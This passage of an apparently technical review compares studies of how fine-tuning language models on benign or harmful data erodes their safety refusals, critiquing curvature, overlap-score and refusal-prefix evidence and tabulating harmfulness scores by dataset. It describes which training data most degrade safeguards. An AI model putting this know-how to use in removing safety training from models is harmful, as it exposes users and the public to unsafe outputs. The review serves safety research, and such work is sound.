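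The paper's other evidence for late damage comes from curvature, which measures how strongly small changes to the weights affect the probability of a refusal. After the 100 benign examples, curvature in part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. The rise for refusals may partly reflect that the model had become less likely to refuse. The researchers estimated curvature from the gradients of known refusals, which are tiny when the model already gives the refusal a high probability. For a single token with probability p, the curvature estimate changes roughly in proportion to (1 − p)², so a fall in p from 99% to 96.7% would raise it elevenfold. The lower probability of refusal can't explain everything, because curvature in the middle layers continued to fall.

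### Comparing the evidence from two papers

Both papers also tested whether a model that had stopped refusing could continue a refusal when given its opening words. Leong and colleagues began each answer with up to 50 tokens of a refusal, which reduced the number of unsafe answers by only about half. The identity-shifted model did worse than the one trained on harmful data.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, a short opening such as "I'm sorry" lowered the attack success rate by very different amounts in two versions of Llama 3.1 that had each been trained on 100 Alpaca examples. The rate fell from 59.60% to 2.12% (4% of the original rate) in the version with about 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 85.70% to 34.85% (41%) in the version with 256.

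Changing the starting model alone moved the figure from 4% to 41%, most of the way to the roughly 50% that remained in the other paper. The papers also used different judges and refusal openings. The gap between 4% and 50% therefore doesn't establish that benign data leave refusal far easier to revive than harmful data do.

### Benign and harmful data under shared settings

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a matched comparison. In its theory, safety is very sensitive to changes in the weights along a small set of directions. If training pushes the weights along these directions from the start, the distance moved along them grows in proportion to training time t. Damage to safety depends on the square of that distance, so it grows as t². If the initial push avoids these directions, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can still bend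 the path towards them. The distance then grows as t² and the damage as t⁴.

Under the theory, doubling the training time in short runs should multiply the damage by 4 for data that push directly against safety and by 16 for benign data that drift into doing so. The experiments report damage only at the end of training, so they don't test this prediction. The proof also has a gap, because it subtracts an error term of order t³, where t is training time. Early in training this term is larger than t⁴, so the stated result doesn't follow. Even if the prediction held, both kinds of data would damage safety along the same sensitive directions, only at different rates.

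The experiments are useful whether or not the theory is right. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, and for each combination of model and method they used the same training settings on every dataset. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the harmfulness of the models' responses to AdvBench requests from 1 to 5, and the table gives the average scores. It leaves out a dialogue-summarising dataset, the only one of the seven that the researchers don't describe as having 100 examples.

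| Training data, 100 examples each | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, full | Llama, LoRA | Llama, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| School mathematics | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Random Alpaca | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| Alpaca selected for damage | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.94 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.82 |
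| Harmful requests and answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Explicitly harmful data did the most damage in every column, so the ranking holds when the training settings and number of examples are equal. The size of the gap varied between columns, from 0.56 points above school mathematics for Qwen with full fine-tuning to 3.79 points above it for Llama with LoRA. The two methods are not matched, because LoRA used the same learning rate as full fine-tuning and ran for three epochs instead of one.

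To connect the damage to a mechanism, Springer and colleagues calculated an overlap score for each fully trained model,

overlap = vᵀFv,

where v is a compressed version of the weight change and F describes how sensitive the model's safe answers are to changes in each direction. With full fine-tuning, explicitly harmful data and the two sets of bad advice had high scores, while the ordinary benign datasets had much lower ones. The researchers class the bad advice as "seemingly benign", but its answers are harmful even though the questions are ordinary. The similar scores therefore don't show that benign and harmful data share a mechanism.

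The score also depends on the size of the weight change v as well as its direction, so doubling v quadruples the score. A hundred examples of medical advice probably push the weights more consistently than a hundred varied Alpaca tasks. Over 25 steps, a perfectly consistent push would move a weight five times as far as a random walk, which could raise the score 25-fold even if the direction were no more dangerous. Dividing the score by vᵀv would remove the effect of size.

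The most interesting result is one the researchers treat as an exception. With full fine-tuning, the selected Alpaca examples made Llama about as harmful as bad medical advice did (3.70 against 3.65), but the resulting model's overlap scores were not clearly different from those for the ordinary benign datasets. The two models had the same starting point and training settings and were similarly harmful, yet they differed on an internal measure, which is the sort of evidence a claim of distinct mechanisms needs. The researchers suggest that the cause was the variety of the Alpaca tasks or noise from compressing the weights. Correcting the score for size and running the training several times on each dataset would help show whether they are right.

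The overlap score had no clear relationship to harmfulness with LoRA, so Springer and colleagues' evidence about mechanism applies only to full fine-tuning. They suspect that LoRA adds strong new directions to the weights, which their measure of the original model's sensitivity doesn't capture.

### Inferring the missing arm

Other studies describe a mechanism after examining model internals for only one kind of fine-tuning data. *DataShield*, which attributes the damage from benign data mainly to greater compliance, measures the model's recognition of harm at the last token of the prompt. If the prompt includes the chat template's tokens, this measure could reflect refusal instead, as in the 2024 probes. It's safer to measure recognition at the last token of the user's request.

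*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2026) infers that benign training shifts safety behaviour within a model without erasing it. The researchers fine-tuned three chat models on Dolly and calculated each model's loss on the same harmful examples before and after. The two sets of losses had correlations between 0.85 and 0.99. But a correlation ignores any change that affects all the examples equally. If training made every harmful example more probable by lowering its loss by the same amount, the correlation would be exactly 1, however unsafe the model had become. The analysis also didn't include a model trained on harmful data, which might have produced equally high correlations.

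Asif and Amiri make the inference in the other direction, from harmful training to benign. They mainly analyze the internals of a model trained on ten harmful examples. With LoRA, this training gave an attack success rate of 70.5% on AdvBench. Training the same model on mathematics, medical questions or general instructions instead gave rates of 35% to 37%. They conclude that benign training can interfere with the same internal structure, but for the benign runs they report only the models' answers and task performance. A model that has partly stopped refusing may have a milder form of the same internal damage, or different damage.

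Adding a second arm helps only if it is comparable to the first. *Safety Anchor* (2026) uses 500 benign and 500 harmful examples, but penalises how far the weights move only in the harmful arm. This design suits the paper's aim of testing whether safety can collapse even when the weights stay close to the original model, but it can't show which data would move the weights further without the penalty.

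*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) compares training on the 1,000 examples ranked most safety-degrading with training on the 1,000 ranked least. In Llama models, the internal representations of harmful prompts shifted markedly only after training on the most degrading examples. Because this compares a damaged model with a largely intact one, the shift may be a sign of damage in general. The most degrading examples also tended to have long, point-by-point answers, so the two training sets differed in format as well.

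### The studies against the controls

The table covers the four studies whose internal evidence bears most directly on the question. "One arm" means that the internal analysis used only one kind of data, so there was no second kind to match it with.

| Control | Leong and colleagues | *When Safety Routing Breaks* | Springer and colleagues | Asif and Amiri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data examined internally | Harmful and identity-shifting | Benign | Benign and harmful | Mainly harmful |
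| Training settings | Same in both arms | One arm | Same for all datasets within each model and method | One arm |
| LoRA or full fine-tuning | Not stated | Full | Both, at the same learning rate | LoRA and edits to activations |
| Data format | Different prompts, answer openings and system prompts | One arm | Different tasks and answer styles | One arm |
| Starting model | Llama 2 only | One version of Llama 3.1 | One Qwen and one Llama model | Llama 3.1 |
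| Safety metric | Average score, matched at about 4.5 out of 5 | Attack success rate | Average score, not matched | Attack success rate and four other measures |
| Judge | GPT-4; Llama Guard 2 for continued refusals | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Each benchmark's own criterion |
| Repeated training runs | Not reported | Two seeds | Not reported | Not reported |
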